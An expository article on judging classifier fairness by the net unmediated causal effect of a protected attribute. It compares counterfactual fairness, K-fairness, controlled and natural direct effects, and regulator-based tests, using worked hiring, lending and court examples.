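# Judging a classifier's fairness by the net unmediated effect of a protected attribute

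## Causal models, protected attributes and mediated influence

A classifier is a rule that turns what an organisation knows about a person into a score, and the score into a decision, such as whether to hire them. Many organisations now obtain the rule by machine learning, which fits it to past cases, and those cases can reflect old prejudices. Law and common morality hold that such decisions should not depend on certain characteristics, such as race, sex and religion, which researchers call protected attributes. "Depend" could mean that decisions differ between groups, or that the attribute helps to cause the decisions. These meanings differ because a gap between groups can exist without the attribute having caused it.

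According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), social science, computer science and American law all use the commonsense idea that discrimination occurs only when a protected attribute causes worse treatment. Experimenters also rely on this idea in audit studies, where they look for discrimination with something like a randomised trial, for example by varying the names on otherwise identical job applications.

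### One hiring gap, four explanations

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses a classifier to hire bookkeepers. One hundred men and one hundred women apply, and the classifier picks 60 of the men and 40 of the women. Some applicants hold an accounting certificate, which counts in their favour. Each row of the table shows a different way these totals could arise.

| Explanation | Certified men hired | Uncertified men hired | Certified women hired | Uncertified women hired |
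|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex acts directly | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Sex acts through the certificate | 56 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 28 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
| Sex acts in both ways | 56 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Sex does not act at all | 56 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 28 of 40 | 12 of 60 |

Sex acts directly if men and women hold certificates equally often but the classifier hires men at a higher rate. It acts through the certificate if the classifier hires 70% of certified applicants and 20% of the others, whatever their sex, but women are less likely to have the certificate, perhaps because their schools steered them elsewhere.

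For the last row, suppose the town has 200 men and 200 women, and 80 of each hold the certificate, so sex does not affect who gets one. Every certified man applied, but only 20 of the 120 uncertified men did, while half the women applied whether certified or not. The pool of applicants then contains 80 certified men and 40 certified women, which produces the gap in hiring even though changing an applicant's sex would change neither the certificate nor the decision. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the same mechanism in police records. If race and some unrecorded factor both influence whom officers stop, race and drug possession can be associated among the people stopped even when they are unrelated in the population. A common cause of the attribute and the outcome can also produce such a gap, and *Partial Identification Approach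 to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) gives birthplace as an example.

The totals of 60 and 40 are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The second and fourth rows agree in every cell, so even recording the certificates does not distinguish them.

This poses a difficulty for the statistical criteria of fairness. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the classifier to choose men and women at the same rate. Equalized odds requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome, such as those who would do the job well. Under statistical parity, all four rows receive the same verdict. Equalized odds also uses data on outcomes, but two causal stories that agree on those data as well will still receive the same verdict. Loftus and colleagues add that where the recorded outcome is itself biased, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still preserve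 the bias. Considerations like these led researchers to propose causal criteria alongside the statistical ones.

### Models, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model states an explanation precisely enough to calculate with. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, build theirs from observed variables, unobserved background factors, and a set of equations saying how each observed variable arises from its direct causes and the background. Write A for sex (0 for a man, 1 for a woman), M for the qualification and Ŷ for the decision (1 for hiring). The hiring case then needs two equations besides the one that settles A:

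M = f(A, U)

Ŷ = g(A, M, W)

U and W stand for everything else that matters, such as an applicant's schooling or references. The model's causal graph has an arrow into each variable from each of its direct causes, here A → M, M → Ŷ and A → Ŷ. A directed path follows the arrows, and two lead from sex (A) to the decision (Ŷ), one directly and one through the qualification (M). Deleting A → M gives the first row of the table, and deleting A → Ŷ gives the second.

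An intervention replaces one of the equations with a fixed value. Setting A to 1, written do(A = 1), differs from selecting the women in the data. In the scenario where sex has no causal effect, the women in the data are hired less often than the men, but setting A to 1 for everybody would not change the hiring rate.

Counterfactuals concern a particular person, and computing one takes three steps. Suppose the qualification is a test score rather than a certificate, its equation is M = 70 − 8A + U, and the classifier hires anyone who scores above 65. A woman scores 62, so the classifier rejects her. The first step, abduction, is to infer her background factor U from her score. Solving 62 = 70 − 8 + U gives U = 0. The second step, action, is to set A to 0, the value for men. The third step, prediction, is to run the equations again with the same U. This gives a score of 70, so the classifier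 would have hired her had she been a man.

A counterfactual claim is only as reliable as the structural equations behind it. Kusner and colleagues concede that these equations are in general unfalsifiable, even for someone who could experiment on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same distribution of data. They ask that such models be treated as provisional conjectures, open to revision when someone measures a previously hidden variable.

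### Total, mediated and unmediated effects

A mediator, such as the test score, is a variable on a directed path from the protected attribute to the decision. If the same woman's sex were switched but her score stayed at 62, the classifier would still refuse her. So her sex affected the decision only through her score.

Which of the two answers matters for fairness depends on whether the score may properly carry the influence of sex. *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that asks a regulator to let its lending software use salary, even though salary is correlated with gender. If the regulator agrees, salary becomes an allowed variable. Other writers call such variables resolving, admissible, critical or exempt.

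The standard definitions of the effects come from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from a conference in 2001. Hiring is one of his illustrations. In a dispute over sex discrimination, he observes, nobody is suing over the effect of sex on qualifications or the effect of qualifications on hiring. The issue is whether sex influences the decision directly, and Pearl modelled his definition on a court's way of putting that question. The total effect compares hiring under the two interventions, with every directed path open:

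total effect = E(Ŷ | do(A = 1)) − E(Ŷ | do(A = 0))

*Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) uses the same formula in medicine. In hiring, the natural direct effect is the effect of switching A from man to woman while leaving each man with the qualifications he has as a man. Pearl describes this as the expected change in male hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they were women's. The natural indirect effect is the expected change if employers still treated the men as men, but the men had the qualifications they would have had as women.

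The table illustrates these definitions with numbers, assuming no hidden factor influences both the certificate and the decision. Effects are percentage-point changes in the hiring rate for a switch from man to woman.

| Explanation | Total effect | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex acts directly | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Sex acts through the certificate | −20 | 0 | −20 |
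| Sex acts in both ways | −20 | −8 | −15 |
| Sex does not act at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the mixed case, the hiring rate is 10 points lower for certified women than for certified men (60% against 70%), but the same for uncertified women and men. Since 80% of the men are certified, treating men's applications as women's would lower men's hiring rate by 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. Giving men the women's certification rate of 50%, while still treating them as men, would lower their hiring rate from 60% to 45%.

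The direct and indirect effects add up to −23, but the total effect is −20. The sum differs from the total because the certificate raises a man's chance of being hired by 50 percentage points and a woman's by only 40, so the size of the indirect effect depends on whose treatment is held fixed. Pearl proves that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total in linear models. In general, the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the opposite switch. Here, giving women the men's certificates would raise their hiring rate from 40% to 52%, so the total is −8 − 12 = −20.

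Pearl's direct effect holds every intermediate variable fixed, which is more than a fairness test usually needs. Suppose that the classifier also reads gaps in people's work history, that women have more of these because of childcare, and that nobody has declared such gaps an allowed variable. The path from sex through the gap to the decision is indirect, but it passes through nothing that could justify it. It is a bypassing path, meaning a directed path from the protected attribute to the decision that contains no allowed variable. The direct arrow A → Ŷ is another. For paths with several mediators, *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) adopts the rule that a path is not bypassing if it contains even one allowed variable. If a work-history gap delayed the certificate, an allowed variable, and only the certificate affected the decision, the path would not be bypassing.

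From here on, the unmediated effect means the attribute's effect on the decision along paths that bypass the allowed variables, when one switches the attribute and holds only those variables fixed. The aggregate criterion requires the net unmediated effect to be zero.

### Counterfactual fairness and the complaint that it is too strict

Kusner and colleagues proposed a test that exempts no path at all. A classifier is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x and attribute a, and for every other value a′ the attribute could take,

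P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

U stands for all the background factors, and Ŷ(a′, U) is the prediction the same person would have received had the attribute been a′. The prediction must have the same distribution in the actual world and in the counterfactual one. This condition tests the total effect of the attribute. It applies to each person separately because the average effect could be zero even if half the population were harmed and the other half favoured.

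The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only variables that the protected attribute does not influence, but there may not be any. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 American law students, and judged that race and sex had biased the entrance scores, the earlier grades and the first-year grades, which left no observed feature to use. They instead used either an estimated latent variable for knowledge or the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. The typical prediction error rose from 0.873 with all features to 0.929 and 0.918 respectively. This increase is fairly modest, and the more serious objection to counterfactual fairness has little to do with accuracy.

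The employer whose classifier treats equally certified men and women identically fails the fairness test, since sex affects who has a certificate. An employer using the test score could pass by adding 8 points to every woman's result. If the score is biased against women by 8 points, that looks like a sensible correction. If it measures a skill that bookkeepers need, many people would say the employer has done nothing that needs correcting, whether or not the schools are at fault. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) points out that legal systems allow for this through the notion of business necessity. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) draws the same contrast between counterfactual fairness, which demands complete invariance, and path-specific fairness, which lets institutions decide which paths are admissible.

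Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness requires of group outcomes. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm satisfying it also satisfies statistical parity. Silva, who helped frame the original definition, disputed this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). The 2017 paper derived parity only under certain conditions, mainly that the observed data exactly determine the background factors the classifier uses. The test-score equation meets that condition, so in that example the employer would have to close the whole hiring gap.

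Kusner and colleagues themselves saw the need for exemptions, and used graduate admissions at the University of California at Berkeley as an example. In 1973 the university admitted about 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants. Individual departments admitted men and women at roughly equal rates, but women applied more often to the selective ones. Kusner and colleagues reason that if applicants control their choice of department, the influence of sex through that choice is acceptable, and they offer a path-dependent version of their definition for such cases. Loftus and colleagues, the same four researchers, later stressed that one can still judge the outcome unfair because of the socialisation behind those choices. The finding of equal treatment within departments also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of department and admission. *Revisiting the Berkeley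 Admissions data* (2025) drops this assumption and develops statistical tests that allow for hidden common causes.

Exempting some paths leaves open how to treat the rest. Under counterfactual fairness, a classifier may use a protected attribute directly if that use cancels the attribute's influence through other paths. The employer who adds 8 points to women's scores uses sex directly, and passes because the addition exactly offsets the effect of sex on the score. An insurance example in Kusner and colleagues' paper has the same structure. Members of one race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents, and aggressive drivers are more likely to do both. In the paper's linear model, an insurer who predicts accidents from car colour alone fails the test, while one who predicts from colour and race together passes, because the weight on race cancels the influence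 of race through colour.

Effects can also cancel among the paths that bypass an allowed mediator. Suppose the bookkeeper's certificate is allowed, and being a woman lowers an applicant's score by five points through gaps in work history but raises it by five points through the direct arrow. Switching the applicant's sex while holding the certificate fixed then leaves the score unchanged, although either path alone would have changed it. Should the remaining influence of sex be judged by its sum, which is zero, or path by path?

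## The aggregate criterion and how it is computed

Anyone who judges the remaining influence by its sum needs a way to compute the sum. Write R(a, m) for the score a person would receive if one set their protected attribute to a and their allowed variables to m, and let everything else follow from the model's equations. The person's net unmediated effect is then

R(1, m) − R(0, m)

and the aggregate criterion requires it to be zero. Putting Ŷ in place of R gives a test of the decision. For any one applicant that test is easier to pass, because someone far above the threshold can lose several points and still get the loan.

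The formula makes no mention of paths. They come in through what the two interventions, on M and on A, do to the model.

### Why one switch reaches every bypassing path

Setting M to m replaces the equation for M with a constant, so M no longer responds to A or any other variable. A therefore cannot affect the decision through any path that contains an allowed variable.

All the other equations stay the same. When A goes from 0 to 1, every variable with an arrow from A changes as it normally would, unless it is an allowed variable. These changes spread through the variables that depend on them until they reach the classifier, travelling along the bypassing paths, which all remain open. *CausalPre* (2025) illustrates this with a variable V1 that influences the outcome Y both directly and through another variable, V2. If an intervention leaves the route V1 → V2 → Y active, the protected attribute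 still affects the decision.

The classifier then turns all its inputs into one number. It receives the changed inputs together, so the difference R(1, m) − R(0, m) already includes every bypassing influence with its sign, and there is no need to separate them first. This helps when inputs interact. If a score multiplied two inputs, the contribution of one path would depend on the state of the other, but switching A would still produce a single difference.

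A variable can lie on both kinds of path. Suppose race affects a person's neighbourhood, which affects their credit score both directly and through their salary, an allowed variable. If salary is held fixed, race still affects the score through the direct effect of neighbourhood, but not through salary.

The size of the net unmediated effect depends on which variables one fixes. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Removing Direct Effects Through Regularization*, stress this about their own fairness measure, which they tested on credit data at Experian. Their measure includes any effect that runs through a variable outside the fixed set, whether they left the variable out on purpose or never observed it.

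### A worked loan model

A bank scores loan applicants. The protected attribute A is 1 for members of a minority group and 0 for everyone else. The score R uses salary (S), the default rate on loans in the applicant's neighbourhood (N), and the applicant's record in a credit-counselling programme (P) that recruits mainly from the minority group. Of these, only salary is an allowed variable. U1, U2 and U3 are background factors.

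S = 10 − 2A + U1

N = 3A + U2

P = 2A + U3

R = S − 2N + 3P

Because the model is linear, the contribution of each path is the product of the coefficients along it.

| Path | Calculation | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Through salary (allowed) | −2 × 1 | −2 |
| Through the neighbourhood default rate | 3 × (−2) | −6 |
| Through the programme record | 2 × 3 | +6 |

The two bypassing paths add up to −6 + 6 = 0, and all three paths to −2. The aggregate test arrives at zero without this table. Fix salary at some value s, substitute the equations for N and P, and the score is

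R(a, s) = s − 2(3a + U2) + 3(2a + U3) = s − 2U2 + 3U3

The attribute a no longer appears in the score, so switching it cannot change any applicant's score when salary is held fixed at any value. If salary can change with a, the score becomes 10 − 2a + U1 − 2U2 + 3U3, and the attribute has its total effect of −2.

The calculation looks like this for one applicant from the minority, with U1 = 0, U2 = 4 and U3 = 1.

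| | Salary | Default rate | Programme record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she is (A = 1) | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| A set to 0, salary kept at 8 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A set to 0, salary free to change | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

In the middle row her score is the same as before, because a better neighbourhood adds six points and a thinner programme record takes away six. The bank's classifier passes the aggregate criterion but fails counterfactual fairness, because the last row includes the two points she loses through her salary.

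If salary had not been an allowed variable, the net unmediated effect would have been −2 and the bank would have failed the aggregate criterion too. But exempting a variable can also hurt a classifier, as Chockler and Halpern show with a bank that approves anyone who has either a high salary or low impulsivity. Every woman in their example has a low salary and low impulsivity, and every man has a high salary and high impulsivity, so the bank approves everybody and switching an applicant's gender does not change the decision. If the regulator makes salary an allowed variable, a woman's salary stays low when her gender is switched. Her impulsivity becomes high, and the bank refuses her because she lacks the high salary that makes up for men's impulsivity.

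### One idea under several names

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, state the criterion in almost exactly this form. They treat a criminal trial as a classifier that convicts or acquits, and what they hold fixed is whether the defendant really committed the crime. With C = 1 for a conviction and Y = 0 for innocence, their principle requires that an innocent defendant's risk of conviction,

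P(C = 1 | do(A = a), do(Y = 0)),

have the same value whether a is 0 or 1.

Di Bello and colleagues judge fairness by whether "all unmediated paths in the aggregate" leave innocent defendants of different groups with the same risk of conviction. They reject the idea that it depends on whether particular paths are objectionable individually. They seem to have added the aggregate wording later. In a short 2023 workshop paper, they described the principle as counterfactual fairness conditional on the target variable, which is the true outcome the classifier is meant to predict.

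The allowed variable here is the outcome, guilt or innocence, and Di Bello and colleagues illustrate its role with two examples. Suppose investigators find size 10 footprints at a burglary. Shoe size depends partly on sex, so sex influences who looks guilty. But the prints count against a defendant only because people with that shoe size could have left them, so Di Bello and colleagues place this influence on a path through the outcome, and their principle permits the evidence. Suppose instead that a prosecutor cites a defendant's childhood exposure to violence, which poverty makes more likely. Poverty then raises the risk of conviction even for an innocent defendant, and this influence does not pass through the outcome.

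Other researchers use a chosen set of variables where Di Bello and colleagues use the true outcome. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) defines causal fairness as requiring the same distribution of outputs under every setting of the protected attribute, at each value of the admissible variables. In its lending example, the type and duration of the loan are admissible because they reflect the applicant's own preferences. In *Capuchin*, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) had earlier called much the same condition K-fairness, where K is the set of fixed variables. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) still uses that name and builds on K-fairness. The underlying quantity, the controlled direct effect, predates all these papers, and Pearl was already reviewing it as established material in 2001.

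### Four versions of the criterion

The formula R(1, m) − R(0, m) does not specify which value m each person gets, or whether the difference must be zero for every person or only on average. Four versions of the criterion differ on these two points.

| Version | Value at which the allowed variables stay | What it averages over | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of Chockler and Halpern | Each applicant's actual value | Nothing | No applicant's decision changes |
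| K-fairness | One value m for everybody, for each m in turn | Background factors | Each decision stays equally probable |
| Controlled direct effect | One value m for everybody, for each m in turn | Background factors | The average output stays the same |
| Average natural direct effect | The value each person would have if A were 0 | Background factors and the values of M | The average change is zero |

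The loan model passes all four, because the attribute drops out of the score for every applicant and every salary. Other classifiers can pass only some of them.

Chockler and Halpern define fairness over contexts, where a context is a complete setting of the background factors, including the applicant's own sex or race. They require that, in every context, switching the sensitive variables leaves the decision unchanged while the allowed variables keep the values they have in that context. Unlike most earlier causal definitions, theirs applies to outcomes rather than their probabilities. They justify this by noting that a regulator who examines a bank's software can see each applicant's inputs, whereas other writers assume that one knows only how probable the various contexts are.

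Chockler and Halpern prove that checking this condition for every possible applicant is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Software with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2^1000 possible applicants. Chockler and Halpern expect little trouble in practice, since a regulator cares about the people who actually apply. Checking one of them only requires rerunning the software for each setting of the sensitive variables, and there are usually few settings.

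**K-fairness.** If K is the set of allowed variables, the condition of Salimi and colleagues is that for every value m,

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0), do(M = m)) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1), do(M = m))

Their own preferred standard, justifiable fairness, demands the same equality for every larger set of variables that contains the allowed ones.

Here do(M = m) means giving everybody the value m. Comparing only the people who already have that value can make a fair process look unfair or an unfair one look fair. Salimi and colleagues imagine a college where both departments admit the highly qualified and nobody else, and where half the men and half the women are highly qualified. Department A nevertheless admits 100% of its male applicants and 80% of its female applicants, and department B admits 44.4% of the men and 20% of the women who apply to it. These gaps arise only because gender and qualifications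 both affect where people apply. If everybody were assigned to department A, it would admit half the men and half the women, so the college is K-fair with respect to department.

An example from Di Bello and colleagues shows the opposite mistake. A jury convicts Black defendants more readily than white ones, but prosecutors also bring weak cases against Black people, so more of the Black defendants are plainly innocent. The two biases can offset each other, so that innocent defendants in both groups are convicted at the same rate. Yet any Black defendant could still complain that the jury would have treated a white defendant differently.

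K-fairness averages over background factors, so it can miss unfairness to individuals. Salimi and colleagues describe a case where an unobserved factor divides applicants into two equal halves. A college admits only men from one half and only women from the other. If every applicant were assigned the same sex, half would be admitted whichever sex it was, so the college is K-fair. But switching any applicant's sex reverses the decision on that applicant, so the college fails Chockler and Halpern's definition as badly as possible.

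**The controlled direct effect.** This measure compares averages at a chosen value of the allowed variables:

CDE(m) = E[R(1, m)] − E[R(0, m)]

For a yes-or-no decision, the average is the probability of a yes, so a controlled direct effect of zero at every m is the same condition as K-fairness. For a score, it is weaker than K-fairness, because the controlled direct effect is still zero if two groups have the same average score but one group's scores are more spread out.

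Authors also differ on what to fix. Pearl's definition holds every other direct cause of the outcome constant, which isolates the arrow from A to the outcome. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) likewise fixes all the observed mediators, together with the observed common causes of the attribute and the decision. In the loan model, either convention would fix the neighbourhood and the programme record as well as salary. The effect would again be zero, but only because the bank's formula does not contain A. The aggregate criterion fixes only the allowed variables.

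**The average natural direct effect.** The last version leaves people's allowed variables as varied as they naturally are:

NDE = E[Ŷ(1, M(0))] − E[Ŷ(0, M(0))]

M(0) is the value that a person's allowed variables would take if A were 0. When M contains only the allowed variables, *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) interprets the net unmediated effect as the total causal effect that does not go through them.

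The natural direct effect is closely related to the controlled one. Pearl shows that in a simple model, where no hidden factor disturbs the relations among A, M and the decision, it is a weighted average:

NDE = Σ CDE(m) × P(M = m | A = 0)

The weights are the shares of the A = 0 group at each value of M. The −8 points in the mixed bookkeeping case were such an average, with weights taken from the men's certification rate.

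An average of zeros is zero, so a decision that passes at every m also has a natural direct effect of zero, and *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* gives a proof. The converse does not hold, as another example from Salimi and colleagues shows. Department A admits only qualified men, and department B admits only qualified women. Half the applicants are qualified, half apply to each department, and gender has no influence on where they apply. Switching applicants from man to woman lowers the admission rate by 50 points in department A and raises it by 50 in department B. The natural direct effect is therefore zero, and the college passes even though each department rejects every applicant of one sex. A regulator who wants to protect individual applicants has a strong reason not to rely on the aggregate criterion alone.

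### What the switch leaves out

All these measures include only effects along arrows that lead out of the protected attribute, so they do not detect a gap that comes from a common cause. Zhang and Bareinboim describe a company that hires on education alone, in a society where education makes people less religious. The hiring rates of believers and non-believers differ as much as possible, but the controlled direct, natural direct and total effects of religion are all zero. Zhang and Bareinboim think a court would want to measure this "spurious" component as well, and they propose a separate quantity for it.

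Chockler and Halpern deal with part of the problem by switching more variables. They count every causal ancestor of a sensitive variable as sensitive too, such as the parents' religion, which is a good proxy for the applicant's own. Under that rule, education would be a sensitive variable in Zhang and Bareinboim's story, and the company would fail unless the regulator had made education an allowed variable. So two people who both say they fix the allowed variables and switch religion can disagree about the same company, depending on which of religion's causal ancestors they also switch.

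### The direction of the switch

In the loan model, it makes no difference whether one starts from a minority member or from anybody else. Pearl points out that, more generally, reversing a switch in a linear model only reverses the sign of the effect. The direction matters when a classifier treats the allowed variable differently for different groups.

Suppose M is the number of training courses an applicant has completed. Every woman takes two and no man takes any. The classifier gives women one point per course and gives men nothing for courses. With A = 1 for women, the model is

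M = 2A

R = A · M

A man who has taken no courses scores 0. Changing his sex but not his courses leaves his score at 1 × 0 = 0. A woman who has taken two courses scores 2. Changing her sex but not her courses lowers her score to 0 × 2 = 0.

| Switch | Courses stay at | Score before | Score after | Natural direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man to woman (0 to 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman to man (1 to 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

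A tester who tried only the switch from man to woman would conclude that the classifier ignores sex among equally trained applicants, when in fact it ignores men's training. The natural indirect effect would not reveal this either, because giving a man two courses while the classifier still treats him as a man leaves his score at 0. The direct and indirect effects of this switch are both zero, yet women score two points more than men. The reverse switch, from woman to man, has a direct effect of −2. Pearl's formula subtracts this from the indirect effect to give the total effect: 0 − (−2) = 2.

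In his own illustration, a patient takes aspirin if and only if he receives a certain treatment, and the treatment works only with aspirin. Starting from the untreated state, the natural direct effect of the treatment is zero because the patient's aspirin intake stays at zero. Fixing the intake at some other level gives a nonzero controlled direct effect. Similarly, the controlled direct effect in the training example is CDE(m) = m, so it is 0 for people with no courses and 2 for people with two. Reversing the direction of the switch at a given m changes only the sign of the effect. But a tester still has to try values of m that are unusual in one of the groups, because this classifier's bias occurs at those values.

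The effect also differs between the two directions for less extreme classifiers. In the mixed bookkeeping case, treating the men as women lowers their hiring rate by 8 points. Treating the women as men raises theirs by only 5 points, because the classifier favours men only among certified applicants and half of the women are not certified.

Researchers who use natural effects therefore have to choose a baseline. Zhang and Bareinboim use the advantaged group, and they also define a version that can be calculated separately for members of a given group. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) uses each person's actual group as the baseline when it defines fairness along selected paths. Applying that rule to everybody switches men to women and women to men, so it covers both directions. Chockler and Halpern's definition also covers both, because their contexts include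 applicants of both sexes with their actual qualifications. A single average natural direct effect covers only one direction, so a tester should compute it twice, once from each group, and require both results to be zero.

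## Choosing the allowed variables and the meaning of switching race or sex

Calculating R(1, m) − R(0, m) requires deciding which variables m covers and what it means to change a person's race or sex from 0 to 1. The choice of variables alone can change whether a classifier passes. In the loan model, the bank passed only because salary was an allowed variable.

### A regulator's list

Chockler and Halpern leave the choice of allowed variables to a regulator who certifies a bank's software. The law supplies an initial list of sensitive variables, such as race and gender. The bank can keep most of its software secret, but it must disclose every input and how it obtains it, and let the regulator run the software on particular applicants. The bank may then ask the regulator to allow certain variables.

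To succeed, the bank would have to show "business necessity". American law accepts this defence for practices with a disparate impact, meaning those that disadvantage one group, whether intentionally or not. The bank might produce data showing that without considering applicants' salaries, its decisions would be so bad that it would stop lending.

Other requests are harder to judge. Chockler and Halpern borrow an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his co-authors, in which a state government hires budget analysts and prefers graduates of prestigious universities because they have done best in the past. The preference disadvantages African-American applicants. Chockler and Halpern say only that the business case for allowing university rank would have to be strong, and that groups who still found the system discriminatory might challenge the regulator's choice in court. Predictive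 value alone can hardly be enough to justify allowing a variable. A bank has little reason to use a variable that does not help it predict, so a regulator who accepted that justification would allow nearly everything, leaving almost no unmediated effect to measure.

The lists can also change. When the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 made new characteristics sensitive in American lending, many banks' existing systems probably became unfair by this definition. Removing a variable from the sensitive list cannot make a passing system fail, because the regulator has fewer switches to try. Adding one to the allowed list can change the verdict in either direction. If the regulator sees merit in a rejected applicant's complaint, she can disallow variables and rerun the case to find which one is responsible.

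A bank could also abuse a variable that the regulator was right to allow. In another example from Chockler and Halpern, a bank receives salaries in many currencies and gets permission to convert them into internal units. During the conversion, it replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, so that a salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The software can now base every decision on gender. But the altered salary is an allowed variable, so it stays fixed when the regulator switches an applicant's gender. The decision therefore does not change, and the net unmediated effect is zero. The regulator can catch the trick only by checking how the bank calculates its inputs, and Chockler and Halpern remark that this takes an alert regulator.

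### Proxies that do not respond to the switch

A proxy is a variable that reveals the protected attribute. If the attribute causes the proxy, switching the attribute also changes the proxy, and the net unmediated effect includes the proxy's effect on the score. It leaves out the proxy's effect when the two are related only through a common cause, because switching the attribute then doesn't change the proxy.

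Suppose an applicant's religion (A) and primary school (K) both follow the religion of the parents (G), coded 1 for a minority faith, and the bank deducts ten points from anyone who went to a minority-faith school:

A = G

K = G

R = 50 − 10K

Every member of the minority loses ten points. But K is not a descendant of A in the causal graph, so switching the applicant's own religion doesn't change the school or the score, and the bank passes the fairness test.

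Chockler and Halpern's rule solves this by treating a sensitive variable's ancestors, here G, as sensitive too. Switching G changes A and K together and lowers the score by ten points, so the bank fails the test. The regulator only needs to switch the sensitive variables at the top of the graph and let the others change as a result. Setting related variables separately could produce absurd cases, such as a Jewish applicant who regularly goes to church. The rule works only if the regulator's graph contains the relevant ancestor.

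It also does nothing about a proxy that the software reads directly from data. Chockler and Halpern give the example of software that works out from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion causes people to celebrate these holidays, but the bank's model treats the holidays as another input, with no arrow from religion. Changing the applicant's religion and rerunning the software therefore leaves the holidays unchanged. The bank's engineers might not know that the software uses them.

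The regulator therefore also runs a statistical test on the inputs. The disallowed inputs, alone or combined, must reveal almost nothing about a sensitive variable X, and they must add almost nothing to what the allowed variables already reveal. The second condition is

|Pr(X = x | allowed) − Pr(X = x | allowed and disallowed)| / sd(X) < ε

where sd(X) is the standard deviation of X and ε is a tolerance that the regulator sets. She estimates the probabilities from the bank's applicants and skips combinations that are too rare to give a reliable answer.

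To show why the second condition is necessary, Chockler and Halpern suggest that owning a pet might go with a high salary among men but not among women. These invented figures fit their description:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High salary, pet | 50 | 25 |
| High salary, no pet | 0 | 25 |
| Low salary, pet | 0 | 25 |
| Low salary, no pet | 50 | 25 |

Half of the pet owners are men, and so are half of the high earners, so neither pet ownership nor income alone reveals gender. But every low earner with a pet is a woman, so learning that a low earner has a pet reduces the probability that the applicant is a man from 0.5 to 0. The standard deviation of X is 0.5 here, so this is a shift of one standard deviation, which exceeds any reasonable tolerance.

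This test is much stricter than the aggregate criterion. In the earlier loan model, race affects both the neighbourhood default rate and the record in the counselling programme, and their effects on the score cancel. If the bank's software uses both as inputs, each carries information about race that salary does not, so the bank could fail the proxy test even though the net unmediated effect is zero. A regulator who followed the whole procedure would reject many classifiers of this kind before she tried switching race or sex. So although Chockler and Halpern use the same formula as the aggregate criterion, they offer little support for letting opposing effects cancel. They also concede that a bank with better machine learning than the regulator might exploit correlations that she cannot find.

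### Allowing only the true outcome

Di Bello and colleagues avoid negotiating over a list of allowed variables, because they hold only the defendant's guilt or innocence fixed. They support this choice with examples of how a protected characteristic can be related to convictions.

In an example adapted from the philosopher Fabian Beigang, courts treat youth as evidence of violent crime. Christians tend to be younger than Muslims in one county and older in another, so the courts convict innocent Christians more often than innocent Muslims in the first county and less often in the second. Anyone who judged the system by error rates would have to call it biased against Christians in the first county and against Muslims in the second. Di Bello and colleagues see no religious unfairness here, because religion is only correlated with age. Changing a defendant's religion would change neither their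 age nor the verdict.

Race influences a verdict directly when the court counts race itself as evidence, whether openly or subconsciously. It does so indirectly when, for example, the court treats a low household income and childhood exposure to violence as supporting evidence, and discrimination has made both more common among minorities. Such a court gives the same verdict to people with the same income and history, whatever their race. Di Bello and colleagues still think it treats minorities unfairly, because if an innocent minority defendant had belonged to the majority, they would probably have grown up in a richer household and so faced a lower risk of conviction. They answer the objection that society is at fault by saying that people who design systems with such lasting effects have a responsibility to take society into account.

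This reasoning alone would also rule out good evidence. If discrimination makes some people poorer, and poverty makes them more likely to commit crimes, then race influences convictions even in a court that relies only on bullet casings and footprints. Di Bello and colleagues accept that influence because it reflects a difference in what people did, so their principle, causal equal protection, restricts only the influence that remains when guilt or innocence is held fixed.

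They contrast the footprints with truthful witnesses who will testify only against Black people. Here race affects the evidence but not the facts. Their formula, which compares innocent defendants, would not detect this bias if truthful witnesses never incriminated the innocent. Detecting it would require the same comparison for guilty defendants, with Y set to 1, which would show that the white ones escape more often.

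Causal equal protection can also require a court to use race explicitly. Suppose segregation has led Black people to live closer to high-crime areas, so unprejudiced witnesses more often see innocent Black people near crime scenes. Di Bello and colleagues would have the court admit such testimony but weight it differently depending on the defendant's race, to offset the greater chance of being seen. Race then influences the verdict in two opposite ways that bypass guilt, so the net unmediated effect is zero.

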